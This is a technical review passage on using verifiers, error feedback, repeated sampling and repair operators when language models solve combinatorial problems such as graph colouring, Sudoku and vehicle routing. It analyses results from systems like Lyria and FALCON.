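A model that checks candidate solutions by reading them has to find the relevant facts, do the arithmetic and keep track of the results for each candidate. It can make a mistake at any step, and may make a different one if called again. If the model writes a program to do the checking instead, it has to interpret the rules only once, and the program applies them the same way every time. People can inspect the program, and running it on hundreds of candidates takes almost no compute.

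An experiment with Lyria suggests how much worse results can be when a language model scores solutions by reading them. Lyria develops its best-scoring candidates further. Tang and colleagues compared a programmed scorer with two language models that had the scoring formula in their prompts. On a small set of problems, the final solutions averaged 84 out of 100 with the program and 51 and 50 with the models. GPT-4o-mini was no better as a scorer than the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, although it was generally better at solving the problems.

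A mistake in a program written by a model, however, affects every candidate. In *VerifierBench*, 19 models wrote programs to check whether AI agents had completed tasks such as fixing code. The programs rejected 79–96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of the valid ones, depending on the model that wrote them. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, came first overall. The results show that a strong model can write a checker that is far too strict. The programs would probably do much better on colouring problems, because the rules are short and exact. Many of the tasks in *VerifierBench* can be completed in ways that a checker's author would not foresee.

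A checker can be too lenient as well. The benchmark *FrontierOR* (2026) contains 180 large optimisation tasks, each with a program that checks whether a solution is feasible. An automated test ran each checker on solutions from Gurobi and triggered a repair whenever the checker reported a violation. This test catches checkers that reject good solutions, but a checker that accepts everything would pass. Fifteen researchers reviewed the tasks by hand and found, among other problems, checks that were incomplete or tested nothing. Anyone who has a model write a checker should therefore also run it on candidates with deliberate errors, at least one for each rule. For a route, the errors could include a missing customer, a repeated customer and an overloaded van.

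If nobody can write a program to check solutions, a language model can do a first check and pass the doubtful cases to a more reliable checker. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies this arrangement, with 4×4 Sudoku as one of its test cases. One model proposes moves, another scores them, and a program that has the solution does the reliable check. In practice, Sudoku moves don't need a model to check them, since the program uses less compute and is more accurate. The arrangement makes more sense when the reliable check takes a lot of skilled labor, for example when an experienced dispatcher has to review each delivery plan.

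## Sending the errors back to the model

The most direct way to use a detector's report is to show it to the model and ask for a new candidate. When a verifier does the checking, this usually works better than a single attempt. It is much less clear that it works better than repeating the original question until an answer passes.

### How the loop works

1. The program sends the model the instance and receives a candidate.
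2. The detector runs the format check and, if the candidate is readable, the constraint check.
3. If the candidate passes, the program returns it and stops.
4. Otherwise the program turns the report into a sentence or two and adds the candidate and the report to the prompt.
5. The model reads the longer prompt and writes a new candidate, and the program returns to step 2.

The loop needs a limit because the model may never produce a candidate that passes. Stechly and colleagues stopped after 15 rounds and kept every earlier candidate and report in the prompt. The loop also works for models that write programs instead of solutions. *HeuriGym* (2025), for example, adds the verifier's messages and the score to the next prompt.

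For a format failure, Stechly and colleagues told GPT-4, "This is not correct. This expression is malformed." They then repeated the task and the required output format. For constraint violations they varied the detail. In one example, GPT-4 coloured a graph with 14 vertices and gave three pairs of neighbours the same colour:

| Level of detail | What the new prompt adds |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | "This is not correct." |
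| First error | Vertices 9 and 11 have the same colour although an edge connects them |
| All errors | The same statement for 9–11, 10–13 and 11–13 |

One Game of 24 transcript shows how a vague format report can mislead a model. The numbers were 1, 1, 4 and 6. GPT-4's first two answers each lacked a closing bracket, but the only feedback was the word "malformed". The third answer contained a correct expression, (6 / (1 / 4)) * 1, after a sentence of explanation. The program rejected this answer as malformed too, presumably because it tried to read the explanation as arithmetic. GPT-4 then abandoned the correct expression and needed five more attempts to get an answer accepted. A more lenient parser would have ended the loop at the third answer.

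### Feedback compared with fresh attempts

Stechly and colleagues removed parts of the loop one at a time to find out which part improves accuracy. They tested GPT-4 on 100 instances of each problem, allowing up to 15 rounds. In the "independent attempts" rows, the model gets the original prompt every time, with no history or error report, and the verifier picks out any correct answer.

| Method | Colouring | Game of 24 | Blocksworld | Blocksworld, disguised names |
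|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 16% | 5% | 40% | 4% |
| Loop, GPT-4 as detector | 2% | 3% | 55% | 0% |
| Loop, GPT-4 reasoning before its verdict | 0% | 32% | 53% | 5% |
| Loop, verifier, pass or fail | 38% | 36% | 60% | 10% |
| Loop, verifier, first error | 37% | 38% | 87% | 8% |
| Loop, verifier, all errors | 34% | – | 83% | 6% |
| 15 independent attempts, verifier | 40% | 28% | 68% | 9% |
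| 25 independent attempts, verifier | 44% | 42% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 answers, no verifier | 14% | 6% | 42% | 4% |

On graph colouring, the four verifier methods with 15 attempts all score between 34% and 40%. With only 100 graphs, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so telling GPT-4 which edges were wrong made no detectable difference, and neither did removing the history. Without the verifier, choosing the most common of 15 answers was no better than taking one answer. Stechly and colleagues therefore credit the gains mainly to having enough guesses and a reliable verifier.

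Fresh attempts also use fewer tokens, because a loop resends its growing history every round. Suppose the instance takes 400 tokens, each answer 100 and each error report 50. Fifteen rounds then use 21,750 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, or 23,250 in total. A fresh attempt uses 500, so the same total would cover 46 fresh attempts if input and output tokens count equally. The comparison at 15 attempts each therefore favors the loop.

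### Why self-critique did worse than one attempt

When GPT-4 checked its own colourings, the success rate fell from 16% to 2%. A loop can lose a correct answer only if the detector rejects it, and GPT-4 rejected about 96% of correct colourings. At that rate, it would accept fewer than one of the 16 correct first attempts in every 100. The loop would send the rest back to the model with lists of nonexistent errors, and would usually run out of rounds on a later, worse candidate.

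The reports also misdirected GPT-4 when the candidate was wrong. On the 14-vertex graph above, GPT-4's critique of its first colouring listed one of the three real conflicts and one invented conflict. The second colouring had only one conflict, between vertices 3 and 11, and changing vertex 3 to the first colour would have solved the instance. The critique missed that conflict and listed three others, all between vertices that share no edge. The third colouring had two conflicts.

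False rejections only partly explain why the loop solved none of the colouring problems. In the separate detection test, GPT-4 rejected about 60% of correct colourings when it reasoned before giving its verdict. At that rate, the loop should have kept about six of the 16 correct first attempts. GPT-4 may have been worse at recognising correct colourings in the loop than in the detection test. On Blocksworld, where GPT-4 judged solutions more accurately, self-critique raised the success rate from 40% to 55%.

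The opposite problem occurs when a model accepts its own answers too readily. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested Reflexion, in which a model judges its own answer and tries again only if it finds fault. A model with 1.5 billion parameters approved its answer to every mathematics question, so it never tried again.

Mirzaei also compared self-correction methods with repeated sampling that used the same number of tokens. There was no verifier to choose among the samples, so Mirzaei used the most common answer. No method reliably beat sampling in any of the 36 comparisons. Sampling did better in all 18 comparisons where a model inspected its own output, though not always by a clear margin. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to leading models.

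### When located errors help

Blocksworld is the exception in the table for GPT-4. The success rate was 87% with first-error feedback, compared with 60% with pass-or-fail feedback, 68% with 15 independent attempts and 40% with a single attempt. With 100 instances, the advantage of first-error feedback is too large to put down to chance, so the general conclusion that the content of feedback matters little is too strong for this problem.

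This is probably because an error in a plan often shows how to fix it. The verifier reports the first action that cannot be carried out and the condition that blocks it, for example that the orange block still has a yellow block on top of it. The earlier actions can all be carried out, so the model can keep them and insert a move. Listing all the errors was no better than listing only the first, perhaps because one early mistake can cause many later ones.

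A colour conflict report helps the model less, because it identifies an edge but not which vertex to change. In the second colouring above, only changing vertex 3 could help, since vertex 11 already had neighbours of all three colours. To work that out, the model has to check the neighbours of both vertices, and GPT-4 often got that kind of step wrong. For routes, "city 1 is missing" gives most of the correction, but "the van is over capacity by two crates" doesn't specify which customer to move or where.

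A precise error report apparently helped only when the model could connect it to something familiar. In the version of Blocksworld with disguised names, the verifier gives an equivalent report, but GPT-4 solved only 8% of instances with first-error feedback and 10% with pass-or-fail feedback.

Instance size should matter too. A correction can keep the parts of a solution that already work, while a fresh attempt has to get everything right at once. This favours feedback over a fresh attempt on large instances, such as a delivery plan with 100 stops, if the model can change one stop without disturbing the rest. But a candidate with a single conflict may still need many changes to become feasible, and then keeping most of it is a mistake.

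### The cost of showing the failed attempt

Step 4 of the loop puts the failed candidate and the report in the prompt, and the two can have opposite effects. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separated these effects in experiments on Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check. They started from one failed proof per problem and gave the model four more attempts under each of several prompts. The table gives the number of problems solved.

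| What the new prompt contains | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| The same, plus notice of a failure | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, failed proof and a similar but wrong message | 27 | 12 |
| Notice and error message, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
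| Notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Showing each model its own failed proof roughly halved its success rate. Qwen copied the failed proof in 16.6% of its new attempts, and DeepSeek did so in 60.8%. Showing a failed proof of a different theorem did no clear harm, so the longer prompt alone did not explain the drop.

For Qwen, the correct error message made up for most of this damage and a wrong message helped much less, so the content of the message mattered. Yet even with the correct message, Qwen did no better than in the fresh attempts in the first row, which were made without information about the failure.

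The error messages also helped mostly with one kind of error, which corresponds to a format failure in a combinatorial problem. Fifty of the failed proofs used the syntax of an older version of Lean, which the checker could not read. Adding the error message raised the number of those problems solved from 8 to 25. On the other 117 problems, the number rose only from 10 to 15, which could be chance.

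Li and Li then ran the loop for up to 64 attempts on 11 problems per model. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when its prompt included its failed proofs and error messages, and in 62.8% when each attempt started fresh. With so few problems, that gap might be due to chance, but DeepSeek's gap, 24.5% against 75.3%, is much clearer. A loop prompt averaged more than 9,000 tokens, while a fresh prompt had fewer than 150. With a budget of 200,000 tokens per run, the loop trailed fresh attempts by about 26 points for Qwen and 74 for DeepSeek. If only the tokens the model writes count, Qwen's loop matched fresh attempts at 20,000 tokens.

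*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) and *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) also found no advantage for feedback over fresh attempts in experiments on small programming models. Writing a proof or a program differs from filling a grid, but the risk of copying plausibly applies whenever the model sees its earlier candidate again. A designer could send the error without the candidate, but a list of wrong cells is of little use to a model that cannot see the grid.

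### Newer models on puzzles

The best recent evidence for telling a model where its errors are comes from Sudoku. Orvalho, Alenyà and Manyà (2026), in *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku*, showed three models pictures of 200 puzzles. After a wrong answer, they either told the model only that the answer was invalid or identified the digits to reconsider, both in text and by highlighting them on the picture. The table gives the number of puzzles solved.

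| Model | Whole grid, validity only | Whole grid, located errors | One digit at a time, validity only | One digit at a time, located errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 73 | 21 | 44 |
| Molmo2 4B | 17 | 28 | 5 | 11 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 10 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

GPT-5.5's gains are large, and every model improved in both modes, but the error reports they received were more informative than an ordinary verifier's. Orvalho and colleagues used a solver that finds the valid grid matching as many of the model's digits as possible and reports the digits that differ. For the earlier 4×4 candidate with two swapped digits, a solver that holds the clues fixed would list only the two wrong cells, not all six cells in conflict. In effect, this marks the answer against the solution, which the solver has already found. The solver solved every puzzle in the test within seconds.

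The experiment also limited each puzzle to 30 minutes and did not fix the number of tokens. It compared two kinds of feedback but did not compare either with fresh attempts. It therefore shows that more detailed feedback can help when errors are sent back to the model, but not that sending them back is the best use of the budget.

Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, tested models on 20 types of logic puzzle, including Sudoku. Models either gave a single answer or worked in a loop, where they could make moves, ask for a check at any time and see which rule they had broken, such as "Duplicate number in row". GPT-5.2 on its highest reasoning setting solved 20.2% of 84 puzzles with a single answer and 56.0% with the loop. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning improved from none to 9 out of 30 with the loop. With extended reasoning, it improved only from 28.6% to 33.3% of 84 puzzles.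 GPT-5.2 without reasoning solved none of its 30 puzzles, even with the loop.

The median run across all models took 29 turns, and GPT-5.2 on its highest setting cost $9.74 per attempt. Since the comparison was with one direct answer, the results don't separate the effect of the error messages from that of the extra turns. The model can also check a partly filled grid, which is an advantage over the basic loop because it can catch a mistake before building on it.

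No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how the detail of feedback affects reasoning models on combinatorial problems while keeping token use equal. Li and Li varied the feedback and matched token use, but they used proofs and turned off Qwen's extended reasoning. An experiment on colouring or routing would need at least three conditions with equal token use: fresh attempts without feedback, pass-or-fail feedback, and feedback that locates the errors.

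### Using errors in an evolving population

Lyria uses error reports in a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It keeps 30 candidates and improves them over 15 generations, rather than repeatedly correcting one. High-scoring candidates are more likely to become parents. Crossover combines two parents into a new candidate, and mutation changes part of a single candidate.

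In the main experiment, the language model performs about 70% of these operations and ordinary code performs the rest. The model's prompt contains the candidates, their scores and up to three errors for each, with instructions to combine the good parts or improve the bad ones. In the crossover code for colouring, if a vertex is in conflict in only one parent, the child takes its colour from the other parent. All other vertices get the colour of a randomly chosen parent.

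This example uses the earlier five-vertex graph, whose edges are 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–0 and 0–2. An asterisk marks a vertex in conflict.

| Vertex | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 0* | 1 | 0* | 2 | 1 |
| Parent B | 2 | 1 | 0* | 0* | 1 |
| Child | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The child takes vertex 0 from B and vertex 3 from A, and the result is a valid colouring. This will not always happen, because a colour that caused no conflict in one parent may match a neighbour's colour in the child.

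For Sudoku, the code creates the child by copying one parent and using the other parent's digit wherever only the copied parent has a reported error. For tours, the code joins the start of one route to the end of the other at a random point, so the child may repeat some cities and miss others. It uses the error reports only to recognise a parent without errors.

Mutation changes the reported positions. In a Sudoku, it puts a random digit in a randomly chosen reported cell, so even if that cell is wrong, the new digit is right only one time in nine. In a colouring, it picks a random vertex and recolours it if it is in conflict. In a tour, it replaces repeated cities with missing ones, which is a much better-informed change.

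Lyria makes about 345 calls to the model, so Tang and colleagues compared it with best-of-345, which draws 345 separate answers and keeps the best. Each cell gives the result for best-of-345 and then for Lyria. The scores are penalised as described earlier.

| Model | Sudokus solved | Sudoku score | Colouring score | Shortest tours found | Tour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6%, 8% | 73, 73 | 86, 97 | 4%, 6% | 94, 96 |
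| Qwen2.5 32B | 8%, 32% | 76, 87 | 87, 96 | 8%, 30% | 97, 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0%, 0% | 55, 61 | 84, 95 | 0%, 4% | 88, 95 |
| Mistral 7B | 0%, 0% | 5, 12 | 84, 92 | 0%, 0% | 80, 89 |

Lyria did at least as well in every cell, and with it Qwen2.5 32B solved four times as many Sudokus. However, the two methods differ in far more than error reports. Lyria also selects parents by score, reuses old candidates and gets extra candidates from code without calling the model. Both methods make a similar number of calls, but Lyria uses more input tokens per call because its prompts contain candidates and errors as well as the instance.

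Tang and colleagues report that no method produced a correct colouring, but this 0% is probably a mistake. Their graphs have nine vertices and a 50% chance of an edge between any two, which gives about 18 edges, so one conflict lowers the score by about 5.6 points. If every colouring had a conflict, the average score could hardly exceed 94. GPT-4o-mini's average of 97 implies that some of its colourings had none.

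Many of the graphs probably have no valid three-colouring. A random graph of this density contains on average about two groups of four vertices that are all connected to each other, and each such group needs four colours. On graphs with no valid three-colouring, Lyria would keep searching for a solution that does not exist.

### What the error-limit experiment can show

In the most direct test of feedback, Tang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 7B on 10 problems and limited each report to 0, 3, 6 or 9 errors. Raising the limit improved the score by 4 points on Sudoku and 7 on colouring, and had no clear effect on tours.

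A test this small cannot establish a small effect, though it can suggest a large one. On ten Sudokus, a 4-point difference in the average score is 40 points in total, which one puzzle could supply by going from 60 to 100. Another experiment gives an idea of the noise: as the share of old candidates that Lyria reuses rose from 0 to 30% to 60%, the Sudoku score went from 59 to 73 to 62. The middle setting may really be best, but swings of that size make a 4-point difference hard to interpret. The 7 points on colouring are somewhat more convincing, since they correspond to roughly one fewer conflict per graph.

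Even a real gain would not prove that the model learned from the error reports, because the crossover and mutation code uses them too. According to the published pseudocode, this code receives the shortened list of errors. With a limit of 0 errors, it would treat every candidate as free of conflicts, so colouring crossover would mix the parents at random and mutation would leave every conflict unchanged. With a limit of 3, it would still treat a fourth conflict as a valid part of the candidate.

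The colouring gain may therefore come largely from giving the code more information about the errors. In a separate test, raising the share of operations done by code from 0 to 60% increased the colouring score by about the same amount, from 91 to 97, but lowered the Sudoku score by 6. To isolate the effect on the model, an experiment would have to give the code the full list of errors throughout and vary only what appears in the prompt.

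As described earlier, Tang and colleagues compared programmed and LLM-based scorers, but they did not do the same for detectors. We therefore don't know how much worse Lyria would perform if a language model wrote the error reports, although GPT-4's invented edges suggest that a weak detector could make crossover discard the parts worth keeping.

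## Selecting and repairing candidates

A program can also use a detector's report without showing it to the model. It can sample several solutions from the model and keep one that passes, or it can edit a faulty one until it passes.

### How much repeated sampling should help

In best-of-N, the model answers the same prompt N times and the detector chooses among the candidates. Suppose for now that the detector is a verifier that makes no mistakes, and that each attempt is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one success is:

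1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

In the experiment by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 coloured 16% of graphs correctly on a single attempt. For 15 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.84¹⁵, or 93%, but GPT-4 coloured only 40% correctly. A bad estimate of *p* can't explain the difference, because even *p* = 0.10 would give 79%.

The mistake is to use one value of *p* for every graph. Suppose GPT-4 has a 40% chance of solving each of 40 graphs and no chance of solving the other 60. It still solves 16% on a single attempt, on average. With fifteen attempts, it solves almost every graph in the first group and none in the second, or about 40% overall, and further attempts add almost nothing. In the experiment, 25 attempts raised the rate to 44%, so GPT-4 may have had a small chance on a few of the harder graphs.

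The correct calculation applies the formula to each instance with its own *p* and then averages the results. This average is never higher than the simple formula's answer, because many of the extra attempts go to instances the model has already solved.

Three other results show the same shortfall to different degrees. One comes from the small model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned for three-colouring. The other two come from LLMCoSolver, a language model that Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained to write solutions to optimisation problems and Liu and colleagues used as a baseline. For LLMCoSolver, success means a feasible solution.

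| Problem and model | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring, GPT-4 | 16% | 15 | 93% | 40% |
| Colouring, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3% | 8 | 17% | 6.8% |
| Independent set, LLMCoSolver | 83% | 8 | over 99.99% | 94% |
| Vehicle routing, LLMCoSolver | 80% | 8 | over 99.99% | 100% |

Although single-attempt success rates are similar in the last two rows, eight attempts were enough to solve all the routing instances but only 94 of the 100 independent-set instances. A developer choosing how many attempts to allow therefore has to measure the success rate at several values of N.

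Tang and colleagues increased N to 1,800 with Qwen2.5 7B and found that the average score rose more and more slowly. They attribute this to the model getting stuck in local optima, but each attempt starts afresh, so there is no continuing search that could get stuck. A simpler explanation is that the model gives good answers to the remaining problems an extremely low probability.

### Choosing among feasible candidates

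For problems with an objective, the program keeps the feasible candidate with the lowest objective value. Let *F*(ε) be the chance that one sample has an optimality gap of at most ε. All N samples have a larger gap with probability (1 − *F*(ε))ᴺ, so the average gap of the best sample is ∫₀^∞ (1 − *F*(ε))ᴺ dε. Liu and colleagues show that if the gaps follow an exponential distribution, this average equals the average gap of a single sample divided by N.

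Their own measurements of FALCON fall much more slowly than that:

| Average gap | 1 sample | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 1.89% | 0.95% | 0.89% |
| Vehicle routing | 5.37% | 3.68% | 3.45% |
| Independent set | 1.18% | 0.87% | 0.81% |

If the travelling salesman gap shrank in proportion to 1/N, it would be 0.24% with eight samples and 0.03% with 64. Differences in difficulty between instances don't explain why the improvement falls short of this, because if the gap on every instance shrank at that rate, so would the average. More likely, the model's samples for one instance are similar to each other and rarely include a near-optimal route.

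Since later samples add so little, FALCON can stop early when the samples agree. If *m* of the first *n* samples match the best one so far, it calculates a confidence of (1 + *m*)/(2 + *n*). It takes at least 8 samples and stops when the confidence reaches 0.85 or it has taken 64. It stops at 8 only if all eight are identical. Across seven problems, this rule used 27 samples on average and gave an average gap of 2.23%, compared with 2.18% for a fixed 64. However, agreement only shows that the model is consistent, so FALCON will also stop at 8 if the model writes the same mediocre route eight times.

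### When the detector makes mistakes

Suppose the detector accepts a correct candidate with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *f*, and the program keeps drawing until the detector accepts something. Each draw yields an accepted correct candidate with probability *pa* and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Anything else leads to another draw. The share of accepted candidates that are correct, called the precision, is therefore:

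*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In terms of odds, selection multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *a*/*f*. It helps if *a* is greater than *f* and does harm if *a* is smaller, however many candidates the program draws. Here is the result for *p* = 0.16, using the acceptance rates that Stechly and colleagues measured for GPT-4 on colourings:

| Detector | *a* | *f* | Precision | Average draws |
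|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 1 | 0 | 100% | 6.3 |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 0.398 | 0.107 | 41% | 6.5 |
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 16% | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.042 | 0.065 | 11% | 16 |

By this calculation, using GPT-4 without reasoning as the detector would take 16 draws and lower accuracy from 16% to 11%. These figures are only illustrative, because most of the wrong colourings in the detection test were not GPT-4's own, and GPT-4 may accept its own mistakes at a different rate.

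### Verifier gain and the choice of judge

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced verifier gain, which is the detector's precision minus the solver's single-attempt accuracy. In the table above, the gain is +84 points for the verifier, +25 for GPT-4 with reasoning and −5 for GPT-4 without reasoning. A developer can estimate it by having the detector judge one batch of candidates, without running the full sampling loop.

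Lu and colleagues tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, including Sudoku, 3-SAT, matrix multiplication, school mathematics and factual questions. The judging model received a problem and an answer, reasoned in writing and gave a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". To validate verifier gain as a measure, they ran the loop with up to ten attempts for 144 solver-judge pairs. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the relationship was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

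The size of the gain is less reliable than the ranking, because the precision formula also uses a single *p*. With reasoning-first GPT-4 as the judge, sampling until acceptance gives a correct answer for 71% of the 40 graphs that GPT-4 solves 40% of the time, and for none of the 60 that it never solves. The overall rate is therefore 28%, compared with 41% from the formula. On a graph that the model cannot solve, each extra draw only gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong answer.

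Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers, somewhat larger when it judged answers from its own family (such as Qwen3 models of other sizes), and largest when the solver came from another family. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Further training in reasoning made Qwen models worse at judging their own answers but better at judging those from other families.

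One proposed explanation is that reasoning models already check their work while solving, so a second check by the same model would find little that the first missed. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models' solutions, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Differences in solver accuracy may explain part of the pattern. The gain can't exceed 100% minus the solver's accuracy, so a strong model that judges its own solutions has little room for improvement, while the other families it judges include many weaker solvers. A strong model's remaining errors also tend to be on harder problems, where mistakes are harder to spot. The link between similarity and false acceptance suggests that family matters as well, but a test with solvers of equal accuracy would be more convincing.

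Sudoku, 3-SAT and two sets of mathematics problems were the four tasks with higher gains in all three settings. Tasks that depended on recalling facts gained less, since checking a fact takes the same knowledge as supplying it. The puzzles were easy, however. Each Sudoku had 12 blanks, compared with 40 in Lyria, and each 3-SAT formula had at most eight conditions, so a random assignment would satisfy roughly half of the formulas. A short program achieves the largest possible gain on both tasks, so the advice to pick a judge from another family is more useful for problems whose rules nobody has turned into code.

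### Repair operators

Selection fails if no candidate passes. A repair operator needs only one candidate, which it edits until the candidate satisfies the constraints. Liu and colleagues require an operator to always produce feasible output, leave feasible candidates unchanged, and keep the size of its edits proportional to the size of the violation.

For tours, their operator deletes every repeat of a city after its first appearance. It then inserts each missing city where it adds the least distance. The earlier five-city candidate 0, 2, 3, 2, 4, 0 visits city 2 twice and omits city 1. Deleting the second visit leaves 0, 2, 3, 4, 0, with length 14. There are four places for city 1:

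| Insert city 1 between | Added distance |
|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 4 + 8 − 4 = 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 8 + 8.5 − 3 = 13.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 8.5 + 5 − 4 = 9.5 |
| 4 and 0 | 5 + 4 − 3 = 6 |

The last option gives 0, 2, 3, 4, 1, 0, which is the shortest tour, with length 20. Lyria's cruder mutation step would replace one of the visits to city 2 with city 1, which gives a legal tour of length 23.5 whichever visit it replaces.

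If a van is overloaded, the operator splits its route where returning to the depot adds the least distance, provided that the first part of the route is within capacity. Take the route A–B–C–D–A from the first example, where each customer needs two crates and a van holds four. Splitting between B and C adds 3 + 5 − 4 = 4 to the length of 14, and splitting between C and D adds 5 + 4 − 3 = 6. The operator therefore makes the first split, which gives the best plan, A–B–A and A–C–D–A, with a total length of 18.

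The published pseudocode for this operator can't be exactly what Liu and colleagues ran. It calls the tour repair on each route with the full list of customers, which would insert every customer into every route. The comment next to the call describes only removing repeats. The pseudocode also lacks a step for handling a customer who appears on two different routes, so an implementation should include one.

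For independent sets, the operator takes two chosen vertices joined by an edge and drops the one with more neighbours in the set, repeating until no conflicts remain. In the earlier graph with edges 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–0 and 0–2, the set {0, 2, 3} contains the edges 0–2 and 2–3. Vertex 2 is in both, so the operator drops it and returns {0, 3}, a largest possible independent set in this graph. The operator never adds vertices, so it reduces the triangle {0, 1, 2} to a single vertex, even though every vertex in this graph belongs to an independent set of two.

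### FALCON's results

FALCON combines the grammar described earlier with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B model, one repair operator per problem and best-of-N selection. Liu and colleagues tested it on 100 instances of each of seven problems. All its solutions were feasible, even with one sample per instance.

| Problem | FALCON, 1 sample: gap | FALCON, early stopping: gap | LLMCoSolver, 8 samples: feasible | LLMCoSolver, 8 samples: gap |
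|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 1.89% | 0.92% | 100% | 1.07% |
| Orienteering | 2.14% | 1.38% | 100% | 1.85% |
| Vehicle routing | 5.37% | 3.52% | 100% | 4.53% |
| Independent set | 1.18% | 0.84% | 94% | 1.04% |
| Vertex cover | 1.85% | 1.08% | 100% | 1.29% |
| Flow shop | 1.76% | 0.86% | 100% | 1.03% |
| Job shop | 9.23% | 6.98% | 100% | 8.20% |

Orienteering means collecting as many prizes as possible within a distance limit. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one endpoint of every edge. In both shop problems, jobs pass through several machines. In a flow shop, every machine processes the jobs in the same order, while in a job shop each job has its own route through the machines.

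The comparison of gaps favours FALCON because, with early stopping, it used an average of 18 to 49 samples, depending on the problem, while LLMCoSolver used eight. The gaps are measured against solutions from conventional solvers, such as LKH-3 for tours and vehicle routes. Those solvers also produced the training examples, so a user could run them directly on these problems.

Without the repair step, FALCON's feasibility rate fell to 94% for tours and 85% for vehicle routing. The average gap improved slightly, from 0.92% to 0.89% for tours and from 3.52% to 3.41% for vehicle routing, but only because the average covered fewer instances. Assuming the other instances kept the same solutions, the repaired ones had average gaps of about 1.4% for tours and 4.1% for vehicle routing. Repair therefore raised the overall average gap only slightly, and it took less than 0.5% of the running time.

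The 94% and 85% probably overstate the need for repair. FALCON draws at least eight samples, and eight were enough for LLMCoSolver to find a feasible answer to every tour and routing instance. FALCON's rates are probably lower because its selection step returns the candidate with the lowest objective value without testing feasibility, which repair normally ensures. With repair switched off, a route that skips a city can be selected because it is short. A fairer ablation would include a feasibility check in the selection step. Judging by LLMCoSolver's results, repair would then matter mainly for independent sets and for any problem where the user can draw only one sample.

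### How much quality repair can cost

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse repair can make a candidate *x*. The proof makes two assumptions:

- The repair changes *x* by a distance of at most α*v*(*x*), where *v*(*x*) is the size of the violation, such as the number of missing cities, and α is a constant.
- Changing a solution by a distance *d* changes the objective by at most *Ld*, where *L* is another constant.

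If *R*(*x*) is the repaired candidate, it follows that:

*f*(*R*(*x*)) ≤ *f*(*x*) + *L*α*v*(*x*)

For cities in a square with sides of length 1, inserting each missing city lengthens the tour by at most 2√2, or about 2.83. Placing a city next to another adds at most a round trip between the two cities, and no two points in the square are more than √2 apart. This bound is very loose, since the shortest tour of 50 random cities in such a square is usually a little under 6 long.

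The first assumption is informative only if α is small, because any instance with finitely many solutions satisfies it for some large enough α. Vehicle capacity is an awkward case because an overload of one crate can force an extra trip across the map, just as an overload of ten can.

The bound also does not make a poor candidate good, because an operator that leaves feasible candidates unchanged will return even a terrible one as it is. The paper's further claim that vertex-cover repair gives a set at most twice as large as necessary therefore cannot hold for every input. Suppose a graph's only edges connect one central vertex to ten others, and the candidate is those ten outer vertices. They touch every edge, so the operator would return all ten, although the central vertex alone is enough.

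### Where the guarantee stops

FALCON can guarantee feasibility because each of its seven problems has a feasible solution that a program can construct without searching:

| Problem | A solution that is always feasible |
|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, flow shop | Any order that includes everything once |
| Vehicle routing | A separate van for each customer |
| Orienteering | Stay at the depot |
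| Independent set | The empty set |
| Vertex cover | All the vertices |
| Job shop | Finish one job before starting the next |

Colouring with a fixed number of colours has no such fallback, but some candidates are easy to fix. For example, a program that looks for a free colour for either endpoint of each conflicting edge would repair the earlier five-vertex colouring 0, 1, 0, 2, 1 in one step.

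That method can get stuck on an even smaller graph. Let A, B, C and D have every edge except C–D, and let their colours be 0, 0, 1 and 2. The only conflict is A–B, but A and B each have neighbours with all three colours. Changing D to colour 1 does not remove the conflict, but it frees colour 2 for B. On a large graph, the program might need a long chain of such moves, and nobody knows a fast way to find it in every case.

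A repair operator that worked in polynomial time for every three-colourable graph would prove that P = NP, because a program could use it to decide whether any graph is three-colourable, which is an NP-complete problem. The program would give every vertex the same colour, run the operator for its guaranteed maximum time, and check the output. The graph is three-colourable exactly when the output is a valid three-colouring.

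A single extra rule can create the same difficulty in a problem that is otherwise easy to repair. Suppose four customers need 3, 3, 1 and 1 crates, and two vans hold four crates each. A model assigns the two large orders to one van and the two small ones to the other. Splitting the overloaded route creates a third route, which breaks the fleet limit, although putting one large and one small order in each van would work. Deciding whether a set of orders fits into a given number of vans is NP-complete.

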